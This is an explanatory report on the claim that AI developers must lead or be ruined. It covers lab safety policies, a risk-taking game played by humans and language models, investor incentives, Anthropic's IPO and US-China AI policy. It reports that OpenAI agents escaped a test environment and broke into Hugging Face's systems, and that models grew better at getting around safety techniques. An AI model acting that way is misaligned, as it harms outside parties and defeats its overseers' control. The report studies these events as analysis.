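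The models also differed in what they responded to. Pham and colleagues trained a separate program to predict each player's next move and measured how much each piece of information contributed to its predictions. The rival's last move accounted for 48% of the total for people and 51% for Claude Sonnet 5, but only 4% for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on how far ahead or behind it was.

Instructions had a larger effect than anything in the race. The researchers told each model how much appetite for risk its company's executive had. The boldest description raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points over the most cautious one, depending on the model. People's own appetite for risk, measured by the gambles, made almost no difference. This suggests that how careful an AI agent is may depend heavily on what the company deploying it asks for.

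In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But with a bold executive, it chose the unsafe option more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect the same problem as in the human data, that players take the lead because they made unsafe choices.

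It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. When the researchers tested a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it could recall the rules 97% of the time but could work out the new state of the race after a move only 22% of the time. A language model can therefore make plausible moves without keeping track of the game.

### From players to companies

The human experiment shows that people with no special appetite for risk will match a rival's risky move. A race could therefore become dangerous without any reckless executives. But a person deciding alone in a 20-minute session, for a bonus of at most £5, is very different from a company.

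Some of the differences suggest that companies would be more careful than the players. A lab has to consider its customers, regulators and reputation, and it will face the same rivals for years. Its decisions also pass through many people, some of whom may object. Other differences suggest that companies would be less careful. The players saw their options labeled "safe" and "unsafe", with the exact risk of each on the screen. A lab seldom knows how dangerous a shortcut is, so it can more easily persuade itself that the shortcut is harmless.

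The game also leaves out the shared hazard. A setback harmed only the player who had taken the risk, and only if that player won or tied. Someone who thinks about a catastrophe that would harm everyone might be more careful than these players, or might decide that one more risk-taker makes little difference.

The language-model results may become more directly relevant, because AI agents already do much of the labs' research. In mid-August 2026, OpenAI's research organization was using 3.1 workdays of agent labor for every workday of human labor, according to Fortune (2026). But choosing an option called "unsafe" for points in a game is weak evidence of how an agent would behave when training a real model.

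### Safety policies that depend on rivals

The labs' published safety policies are more direct evidence, because two of them state that a competitor's behavior can change what the lab will do.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. But if a rival develops or releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require".

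Under the clause's conditions, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that lowering its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. It must also keep its safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer", which it presents as a way to avoid a race to the bottom. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it, including from Max Tegmark, president of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute.

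The last condition prevents one kind of spiral. If two labs had this clause, neither could use the other's adjustment as a reason to lower its own safeguards, because the lab that adjusted would still be the more careful of the two. But a third lab with no safeguards could lead both to lower theirs, limited only by their own judgment of the overall risk.

The clause covers both misuse and the danger that a model escapes its developer's control, but it makes much more sense for misuse. If anyone can already use an unprotected model to plan a cyberattack, protecting a second model with the same abilities prevents less harm. However, one lab's uncontrolled AI does not make another lab's AI any safer.

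OpenAI called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach to serious risks in a new document on legal compliance in May 2026, so the clause was still in force. OpenAI began rewriting the framework in August. The clause is evidence that the company expects competition to affect its safeguards, but not that competition has already affected them. OpenAI has promised to announce any use of the clause, so the public should know if it is used.

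Anthropic went further in February 2026 and removed its commitment to pause training. It had introduced its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in 2023, and the 2025 version still described the policy as a commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate protections. PC Gamer quotes an earlier explanation that this could require the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models".

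The current version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* took effect on July 8, 2026. It separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its rivals from its recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic writes of these recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research.

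The difference between the lists can be large. For AI that could help a well-funded team create new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that every frontier lab make a strong case that such a team could not misuse or steal the model. It thinks this would probably take security at about level four on the common five-level scale. In its own plan, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already uses against less advanced weapons, applied to more kinds of use. It also promises to advise policymakers on detecting the threat.

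Anthropic has also made commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same, which is how a player in an assurance game behaves. A rival's good conduct would therefore raise Anthropic's obligations, whereas OpenAI's clause can lower OpenAI's obligations when a rival behaves badly.

The case that competition caused the change is fairly strong, because Anthropic itself attributed the decision to "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, as Firstpost reported. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". The chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had recently suggested that no single company could slow down without the involvement of regulators.

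Still, the policy contains two reasons for caution. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, pausing while others continue, "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to the prospect of losing ground rather than to an actual loss. It also writes that it cannot yet specify which tests will show that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. A promise to pause at a threshold nobody can measure would be hard to keep even without competitors. Companies may also prefer to blame competition when they give up a promise that has become burdensome.

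In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz writes that blaming competitive pressure oversimplifies the decision but "doesn't seem wrong". He also reports that many outsiders think Anthropic broke its word. A weaker promise does not necessarily mean weaker safeguards, and the new policy requires detailed risk reports and some outside review. But it removes the one commitment that would have forced Anthropic to stop when stopping was against its interests.

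### Shorter testing

There is little evidence about how long labs test their models. In April 2025, The Decoder described reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4, which it released in 2023. If the reports are right, OpenAI spent less time looking for problems in later, more capable models than in GPT-4.

OpenAI's explanation is that advances in reasoning let it improve its models more often, so it needs tests that suit "a faster cadence of model deployment". Its framework relies on automated tests for every model it covers, with slower, deeper investigations from time to time. Automation can make a review both shorter and better, so the number of days a review takes is a poor measure of care. It would be more useful to know whether testers asked for more time and managers refused because a rival was about to release a model.

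Competition probably contributes to the faster schedule, since a lab with no rivals would have less reason to release every improvement quickly. But such a lab would still want revenue from new models and would still save money by testing less. The reports are stronger evidence that OpenAI's practice changed than of why it changed.

Gaps in monitoring are better documented. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had not been monitoring all the training runs in which its models used tools, and had concentrated on those it considered most dangerous. The wider monitoring it introduced that summer requires about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models themselves use. Computing power used for monitoring is not available for research, so a lab in a race has a reason to monitor less. But any company might try to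 save that much computing power, and OpenAI did not say that competition was the reason for the gap.

### When labs held back

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and several other services. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reported that this was the first time the company had paused part of its AI development over safety concerns.

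OpenAI's second reason was that on August 7, it decided an unreleased model called Astra might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. At that level, its framework required it to "halt further development" until it had specified good enough safeguards. OpenAI moved some of Astra's training into more secure systems and kept much of the rest on hold. When it announced all this on August 18, its largest planned reinforcement learning run had still not started. Its vice president of research and safety, Amelia Glaese, said that teams would have to wait "as long as it takes" to meet the new requirements, according to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*.

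The pause was a real case of unilateral restraint, and OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research". This is evidence against the strongest form of the lead-or-ruin claim, that even a short stop would ruin a lab.

The restraint was limited, though. Smaller training runs and product work continued. OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update its framework before any model reached the Critical level, but it announced the update 11 days after deciding that Astra might have reached it. The pause also did not visibly set back OpenAI's plans. According to Fortune, the company said in early September that it had met a goal, set the previous autumn, of having a model that could work as an "automated research intern" by that month.

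Much of the danger also fell on OpenAI itself. Agents that break out of its test environments can damage its systems, expose it to lawsuits and frighten its customers, so even a company that cared only about winning might have paused. The incident shows that competition does not override every safety concern, but it is weaker evidence about how a lab would treat a risk that falls mainly on other people.

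Accounts differ somewhat on what prompted the pause. Axios reported Sam Altman as saying that the breach had forced OpenAI to stop training, but the company told Forlini and other reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically". In both accounts, OpenAI paused because of evidence of danger from its own models.

Anthropic held back the first version of Claude in 2022. In April 2026 it described Claude Mythos, an unreleased model that had learned to find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software for nearly two decades. A lab that holds back a release gives up sales, but this need not slow the race, since the lab can still use the model for its own research.

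In late September, OpenAI proposed a stricter standard in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. It argued that labs should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Ideally the documents would amount to safety cases, the structured arguments about risk that the aviation and nuclear industries use. OpenAI called this an "aspirational north star" and was still writing the framework to put it into practice.

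### A race to the top

Some people at the labs hope that competition can make developers more careful. In a "race to the top", one lab adopts a better safety practice, and its rivals copy it because customers, employees and lawmakers begin to expect it. If this works, a careful lab near the front can improve the whole industry, even if it never gets far enough ahead to stop its rivals. That gives some support to the argument that careful developers should compete at the frontier.

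Labs copy each other's safety practices. OpenAI acknowledged in its 2025 framework that two of its new kinds of safety report resembled Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework had influenced how it chose which dangers to track. Anthropic says its own policy encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt similar frameworks and influenced laws in California, New York and the European Union, according to *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), MarketNews' summary of the company's announcement.

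Labs may have copied each other's practices for reasons other than competition. They also borrow ideas because they are useful, and the danger from their models was growing for all of them at the same time. The law has since become another reason. OpenAI published its May 2026 compliance document to explain how its practices fit California's and the EU's rules. The most lasting result of a race to the top may be that a voluntary practice becomes law, but after that, labs follow the practice because regulation requires it.

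Labs also have a stronger incentive to compete on safety for some risks than for others. A business will pay for an AI agent that doesn't leak its files or delete its data. It has less reason to pay extra to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that would harm its competitors just as much, and it would have trouble telling which lab's product carried the lower risk. Labs are therefore more likely to compete by improving reliability and visible safeguards than by slowing down.

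The human experiment gives the idea some support, because players were more likely to choose the safe option when their rival had just done so. But the players could see every move their rival made. Outsiders can read a lab's safety report, but they usually cannot see whether the lab cut corners during training, so rival labs have less to respond to.

A developer that drops a safety commitment can also set an example for others. Mowshowitz reports that after Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause, some people asked why any other lab should make one. OpenAI still had a written requirement to halt at the Critical level, and it partly followed that requirement in August. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was by then rewriting the document that contained the requirement.

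## How does the claim affect investors?

If one company is going to take most of the AI market, even a small chance that a lab will be that company can justify a huge investment in it. The claim that a developer must lead or be destroyed then becomes an argument for buying shares. It also puts more pressure on labs to stay in the race, because a lab that raises money by promising to lead must keep leading to justify the price investors paid.

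Suppose, with invented numbers, that companies selling AI will earn profits worth $4 trillion in today's money, before subtracting what they invested to compete. Ten labs invest $300 billion each, and each has a 10% chance of coming first.

| What happens | Combined profits | One lab's expected profits | After its investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One lab takes everything** | $4 trillion | $400 billion | $100 billion gain |
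| **Ten labs share equally and prices hold** | $4 trillion | $400 billion | $100 billion gain |
| **Ten labs share equally and price cuts halve profits** | $2 trillion | $200 billion | $100 billion loss |
| **One lab wins, but fast-falling prices leave it a quarter of the profits** | $1 trillion | $100 billion | $200 billion loss |

Sharing the market does not in itself make the investment worse. A guaranteed tenth of $4 trillion has the same expected value as a one-in-ten chance of all of it, and is much safer. Investors do worse when labs have to cut their prices, which is more likely when several labs sell similar products.

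How hard a lab should race depends on whether one winner takes the whole market or several labs share it. If the winner takes everything, spending another $100 billion to raise a lab's chance of winning from 10% to 15% brings an expected $200 billion. If the labs share the market and the same spending raises one lab's share from 10% to 11%, it brings at most $40 billion. Investors who expect a single winner therefore have more reason to want speed.

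Every lab's investors can reason this way at once. If the backers of all ten labs put their own lab's chance of winning at 20%, each group would be willing to invest up to $800 billion. Together they could spend as much as $8 trillion on a prize worth $4 trillion.

Once a lab has raised money, slowing down gets harder. The lab signs long contracts for computing power, which it must pay for even if it trains nothing. Investors price its shares on the expectation of rapid growth, so a delay can make the next funding round more expensive and reduce the value of employees' shares. To keep growing, the lab needs new models, which require still more computing power.

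### The risk of investing too little

Large technology companies have a version of the argument for investing in AI that doesn't depend on winning. In July 2024, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told analysts that investing too little in AI was a far greater risk for Google than investing too much. A company with too many data centers can find other uses for the extra ones, but one with too few might lose its main business to a rival.

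Overbuilding is less risky for Google than for Anthropic. Google can pay for a mistake out of its advertising revenue and rent spare servers to its cloud customers, whereas Anthropic gets nearly all its revenue from AI tools, as TechCentral.ie points out. Spare capacity is also worth least when everyone has overbuilt at once, as owners of fiber-optic cable discovered after the 1990s boom.

Anthropic disclosed in October 2026 that it had agreed to pay more than $475 billion for computing capacity over the next seven to ten years, according to Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic's IPO prospectus*, a Wall Street Journal report. With deals to lease chips, the total could exceed $750 billion. OpenAI had already raised its projected spending on computing power to about $750 billion through 2030. By Anthropic's first day of trading in November, EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards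 Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026) put the company's infrastructure commitments at $900.9 billion. Anthropic could still avoid some of this spending, because its deal with Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, allows either side to cancel with 90 days' notice.

Investors were eager to fund frontier AI developers. Anthropic raised $65 billion in May 2026 at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion. Fortune (2026) reported that investor demand was so intense that it raised concerns about schemes to exploit fear of missing out.

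Anthropic and OpenAI competed to go public first. Analysts cited in the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* argued that going first could be decisive, because investors might not want two giant AI offerings at once. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) gave the order less weight, since Wall Street already knew both companies well. Anthropic went first, and OpenAI put off its own offering until 2027. Going second has at least one advantage, because OpenAI has time to see how investors treat Anthropic.

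### Aschenbrenner's essay and fund

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, started an investment fund based on the national version of the claim. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would recognize the importance of AGI and warned that "the free world's very survival is at stake." He argued that the United States needed to build about a trillion dollars' worth of computing power and energy supply to beat China. He wanted the country to build a lead and then use part of it for safety.

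Shortly afterward he launched a hedge fund, Situational Awareness LP, which invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centers. Transformer put the fund's assets at more than $1.5 billion in 2026.

These holdings are a bet that the race will be expensive, whoever wins it. A chipmaker sells to the lab in second place as well as to the leader, so the fund could do very well even if no lab gained a lasting lead or made much profit. High returns would show that Aschenbrenner was right about how much companies would spend, but not that the free world's survival depended on that spending.

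The fund gives Aschenbrenner a financial interest in the build-out he recommends. This doesn't mean he was insincere, since he published his argument first, and someone who believed it would naturally invest accordingly. But anyone who now takes his policy advice should know that he stands to profit if governments follow it.

### What Anthropic told its investors

Anthropic's initial public offering is the largest test so far of what investors will pay for a stake in a leading AI developer. On November 19, 2026, the company sold 980 million shares at $83 each, raising a record $81.3 billion, according to Business Today's *Dario Amodei vows to resist business pressure on AI safety*. The share price rose 17% that day, valuing Anthropic at about $1.75 trillion.

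In the prospectus, Anthropic suggested a market of $40 trillion, its estimate of the economic value of all the work that knowledge workers did worldwide in 2025. Even if AI could do all of that work, its sellers might not collect $40 trillion, because competition could leave most of the benefit with their customers. The investment research company Morningstar found that the price of processing the same amount of text, at the same level of performance, had fallen 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. OpenAI cut the price of one flagship model by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of its Opus model by 20% in September.

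Anthropic also warned investors that differences between advanced models "may narrow". This seems to conflict with another of its warnings, which Mowshowitz takes to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without recursive self-improvement. Both could be true if models stay similar until one lab's AI can improve itself much faster than the others'. An investor would then be paying for a chance at this event, which might never happen, and earning ordinary competitive profits in the meantime.

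Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints. It said, for example, that it had delayed the first stage of training for a new model by more than a month to better protect the model against theft. It also warned that its duty to the public might lead it to "delay or abandon opportunities" at the expense of its near-term share price, according to the paraphrase of the filing in NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*

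On the day Anthropic went public, Amodei went further and promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that the company's systems were safe and would remain under human control. In a television interview, he compared AI's help in building new models to being able to drive at 200 miles an hour instead of 60, and suggested driving at 90 while working out how to go faster safely. In that analogy, Anthropic would still be moving 50% faster than before. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic’s IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) notes that METR had recently found the company developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

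### Why catastrophe barely affects the share price

Anthropic devoted about 94 pages of its prospectus to risks, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company said that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that this might make it harder to measure whether they were aligned. It also warned that a catastrophe might cause more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*.

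Investors have little financial reason to act on these warnings, because they cannot lose more than they put in. Amodei has estimated the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. An investor who expected Anthropic's shares to double if all went well would still have an expected gain of 50% after allowing for a 25% chance of losing everything.

A catastrophe that killed everyone would also wipe out anything else an investor might have bought. Mowshowitz makes this point about Anthropic's shares and bonds, which would then perform identically. Selling a risky lab's shares therefore does not protect the seller, and a high share price is poor evidence that investors consider a catastrophe unlikely.

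### Shareholders with little control

Anthropic's governance gives investors very little power to make it move faster. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh shareholders' interests against a public purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders effectively choose the other three.

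Anthropic's founders also jointly control a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, no matter how many shares the public buys. According to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*, the company wanted extra votes for its founders partly to protect them from outside shareholders.

This arrangement depends heavily on the founders, who can dissolve the trust if all seven agree and a majority of voting shareholders support them. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR (*Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?*, 2026) that founders and employees could unite against the trust in a dispute over whether to delay a model for more tests. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance in general, with no special focus on AI safety.

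Anthropic shareholders who cannot outvote the founders can still sell their shares. Tallarita expects the share price to fall when the company makes a safety decision that hurts profits, and investors to apply pressure as a result. The founders each have a stake worth more than $20 billion, and the company's 5,300 employees together hold an estimated $232 billion in shares. A delay that lowers the share price could therefore cost the people who decide on it a great deal of money, though the founders have said they will give away 80% of their equity.

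The flotation also makes it easier for Anthropic to survive a delay. In November the company added $107 billion, including proceeds from a private share sale, to the roughly $131 billion it had held in June. If its $475 billion of computing agreements fell due in equal yearly amounts, the total would cover them for about three and a half to five years without any revenue. The company has other bills, and the payments will probably not be equal, but it could afford a pause of several months. Amodei said the money put Anthropic in a stronger position to resist business and political pressure.

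### Overbuilding and "doom marketing"

Skeptics think the whole industry is building more than it can pay for. New Constructs, an investment research firm, called Anthropic's offering "an unprecedented test of investor gullibility." The International Monetary Fund worries about how closely AI companies' finances are connected. Google and Amazon, for example, own shares in Anthropic, resell its models and expect to receive about $110 billion each for supplying it with computing power. If AI earned less than expected, share prices could fall, debts could become harder to repay and promised revenue could fail to appear at the same time.

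Anthropic also depends on a few large customers. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) reports that two of them, widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft, provide about a fifth of its revenue. Both also supply Anthropic with computing power. The danger extends to people who never chose to invest in AI, because AI companies accounted for nearly three-quarters of the 2026 gains in the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies.

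The claim that a developer must lead or be destroyed makes overbuilding look more likely. OpenAI and Anthropic each have plans that could cost about $750 billion, and if one lab takes most of the market, at least one of those plans will fail. Investors as a group would do much better if the claim were false and the market were large enough for several labs to profit.

Critics also say the labs' warnings are a form of advertising, because an AI that could threaten humanity sounds powerful enough to be worth trillions. In June 2026, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its peers agreed and someone could enforce the agreement. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing".

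Karpf (2026) makes a milder criticism in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* He believes Amodei's concern is genuine but secondary to his commercial ambitions, because Amodei "is not worried enough to delay going public." Amodei could reply that a careful developer needs money to stay at the frontier, but that argument would justify almost any fundraising. Investors and the public therefore need to look at what the company gives up for safety as well as how much it raises.

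The prospectus is weak evidence that Anthropic uses fear of AI to attract investors, because companies that sell shares to the public have to disclose their risks, and long lists of risks are common. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic instead played down both the danger and its willingness to pay for safety in order to sound like a normal company. If fear of AI sold shares, the company would have had good reason to emphasize the danger in the prospectus.

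### Revenue, profits and the price of shares

The best reply to the charge of overbuilding is that customers are paying. Anthropic's revenue was nearly $4.6 billion in 2025 and $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. The number of customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to 11,900 in the 12 months to September, according to Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026). Malik Ahmed Khan, an analyst at Morningstar, argues that even a 90% price cut would not reduce total spending on AI if usage kept growing at its current pace, though usage would have to grow tenfold to offset a cut that large.

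Rapid sales growth makes it difficult to tell how much money the claim that a developer must lead or be destroyed has attracted. Aschenbrenner built a fund on a version of the claim, but someone could have bought Anthropic's shares just because its sales were growing quickly. Anthropic's expected valuation fell when its models slipped behind its rivals', which suggests that investors care about leading. However, its revenue growth slowed at the same time, and that alone could have lowered the valuation.

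There is less evidence on profits, and it is more recent. Anthropic reported a net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of 2026, but about $72 billion of that came from financial instruments it had used to raise money, whose value rose as the company became more valuable. Its operating results are more informative. It had an operating loss of more than $8 billion in 2025, according to Business Today's *Anthropic IPO*. In the second quarter of 2026 it made an operating profit of $974 million, the first in the six quarters it disclosed, while OpenAI's losses grew.

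In the third quarter Anthropic had revenue of $16.8 billion and an adjusted operating margin of 11%, which implies a profit of about $1.8 billion before some costs that adjusted figures leave out. At that rate, the company's value on its first day of trading was nearly 240 times its yearly operating profit, so the share price depends mostly on future profits. But Anthropic made its third-quarter profit while its models lagged behind its rivals', which is some evidence that a lab can make money without leading.

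## How does the claim affect the public and governments?

The national version of the claim, that the United States must beat China in AI or lose its security, has influenced American policy since 2017. The journalist Yi-Ling Liu traced its history in Transformer in May 2026, drawing on a forthcoming paper co-written with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Transformer's editor Shakeel Hashim, and Coleman Snell. They found that technology companies had used the race with China to promote export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation.

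The four criticize the race story, and Ó hÉigeartaigh calls its strongest form a "dangerous fiction". But Liu also scrutinizes Transformer's main funder, Coefficient Giving. Under its former name, Open Philanthropy, it funded two research groups that seem to have influenced the Biden administration's thinking about China.

### From China's AI plan to chip controls

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Americans in defense and technology noticed immediately. The defense contractor Booz Allen and the think tank CSIS wrote in a sponsored article in The Atlantic that the AI contest with China could matter more than the space race. Also in 2017, according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the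 government to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch.

Mark Zuckerberg used the argument to oppose regulation in 2018, when he testified to the Senate about Facebook's Cambridge Analytica data scandal. He warned that if the United States restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition, "we're going to fall behind Chinese competitors." According to the AI Now Institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0*, the industry later used a similar argument against a federal data protection law and a package of antitrust reforms.

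In 2021, the National Security Commission on AI, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, gave the argument official backing. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* recounts the commission's warning that the United States would probably lose its lead to China within a decade unless it acted. The commission recommended a fivefold increase in the Pentagon's AI spending, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment.

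In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. Liu reports that some of the officials behind the controls had worked together at CSET, the Georgetown research center, or in the White House science office. One of them, Jason Matheny, had also worked at Schmidt's commission. The prospect of AGI partly motivated them, and after ChatGPT's release that November, more of the administration came to believe that whoever built AGI first would gain lasting dominance. The claim probably changed policy, because people who believed it were writing the rules, though ordinary military concerns could also have justified the controls.

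### DeepSeek and the second Trump administration

Donald Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, the day the Chinese startup DeepSeek released its R1 model. The next day Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of Scale AI, which prepares data for AI developers and the military, ran a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post that read, "Dear President Trump, America Must Win the AI War." Within days, Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer told colleagues that people were calling DeepSeek's release AI's "Sputnik moment", according to *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged* (Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder, 2026).

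Trump also revoked Biden's executive order on AI on his first day in office. His AI adviser, David Sacks, said R1 showed that this was the right decision. But Trump had promised before the election to repeal the order on day one, so R1 was a new justification for a decision he had already made. The argument's influence is hard to measure because politicians also use it to defend decisions they made for other reasons.

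Politicians from both major US parties use the claim. At a Senate hearing in May 2025, Republican Ted Cruz said that America "has to beat China in the AI race", and Democrat Maria Cantwell said "we want to win against China". Altman, testifying at the same hearing, asked for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down". *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites these remarks as examples of an arms-race framing that has encouraged deregulation.

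In July 2025 the Trump administration published its AI Action Plan, which describes the United States as "in a race to achieve global dominance". The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers, discouraging state AI laws, building data centers faster and buying more AI for the military. Trump presented it at an event called "Winning the AI Race". Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* pointed out that nobody had defined what would count as winning.

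### One argument for opposite policies

The table shows some of the policies that people have defended as ways to beat China.

| Policy | Argument | Some supporters |
|---|---|---|
| **Restrict chip exports** | Chinese labs will advance more slowly | Biden administration, Anthropic |
| **Export more chips** | The world will depend on American technology | Nvidia, David Sacks |
| **Buy more military AI** | The better-equipped army will win | Palantir, Scale AI |
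| **Regulate less** | American labs will advance faster | Meta, Andreessen Horowitz |
| **Loosen copyright rules** | American labs will have more training data | OpenAI |

The first two policies contradict each other because their supporters mean different things by winning. Biden's officials wanted to keep China from reaching AGI first. Several of Trump's advisers doubt that AGI is close, and one of them, Sriram Krishnan, called the idea of imminent AGI "a distraction". If AGI is not coming soon, depriving China of chips matters less and market share matters more. Sacks has said that winning means the world runs on American technology.

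The disagreement was public by September 2025, when the administration planned to let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for 15% of the revenue. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei as saying that such sales were "mortgaging our future as a country". AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, agreed that the most advanced chips should stay under export controls, but also wanted American technology to spread abroad.

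Opponents of regulation have been more united. In 2024 California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required companies to test powerful models for safety before releasing them. A website funded by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Responsible Statecraft, Meta spent more than $85 million on a campaign through the American Edge Project, whose advertisements called AI regulation "pro-China legislation".

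Some witnesses also told Congress that regulation was a Chinese idea. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a study of Senate hearings in 2023 and 2024, quotes Rijul Gupta, head of the company DeepMedia AI, urging senators not to copy China's rules. This argument is hard to reconcile with the fear that American rules would give China the lead, because if China already regulates AI strictly, its companies have to slow down for rules too.

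### Belief and self-interest

Most companies have favored the policy that suits their business. Nvidia loses sales when the government restricts chip exports, while Anthropic sells no chips and competes with the Chinese labs that want them. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while seeking military work, and Scale AI won a $249 million Pentagon deal in 2022. In its comments on Trump's Action Plan, OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times and cited it in support of every proposal.

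But people who profit from the claim can still believe it. Werner (2024), in *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable*, found that Amodei and Altman's early writings showed a deep conviction that the winner of AI would take everything. Many of the researchers and officials who supported the 2022 controls had no chips or software to sell. Other advocates seem more opportunistic. Zuckerberg warned the Senate about Chinese competitors two years after he jogged around Tiananmen Square while trying to win the Chinese government's favor.

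People who lobby in Washington think the argument works. The investor Marc Andreessen has said that policymakers who favor regulation change their tone when he brings up China. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Liu it was "an open secret" in Washington that almost any proposal can succeed if its backers link it to China. These accounts are based on personal experience and don't show how many laws would have turned out differently without the argument.

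### How Washington's arguments reach Beijing

An American executive who says that the winner of AI will dominate the world is usually trying to persuade Washington, but Chinese officials can hear the claim too. If they believe it, they must expect an American victory to leave China permanently under American power. Werner writes that China could respond by speeding up its own AI, perhaps by stealing American models, or by trying to stop American progress by disrupting the supply of advanced chips. It might even attack Taiwan. The prediction of a race would then have helped to cause it, because any of these actions would give Americans more reason to race.

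Verity Harding, DeepMind's first global head of policy, makes a similar argument in a Cambridge University essay collection. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports her warning that countries in a race with no known end will follow a single principle, "don't slow down, and don't help anyone else speed up".

China has responded to American actions. After the chip controls, it restricted exports of gallium and germanium, two materials used in chipmaking, and in May 2024 it announced a $47.5 billion fund for its own chip industry. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes how Chinese developers adapted with models that need less computing power. Brookings' *Are the US and China really in an AI "race"?* (2026) says Chinese policymakers have an incentive to make the country fully self-reliant in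 chips.

The claim probably influenced China indirectly. Belief in a race contributed to the controls, and the controls gave China a new reason to build its own chips. But these responses do not show that American rhetoric itself changed China's behavior. Losing access to chips would have hurt Chinese companies even if no American had mentioned a race. The 2024 fund was also China's third in a decade, so its drive for self-reliance began before the controls.

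There is much less evidence that words alone had an effect. Samm Sacks was at a conference in Shanghai when the Trump administration released its Action Plan. A Chinese participant there said that the plan's opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. A self-fulfilling prophecy would work this way, with American rhetoric weakening the Chinese officials and scientists most likely to favor restraint. But this is one person's remark, and nobody has shown that the plan's wording changed policy.

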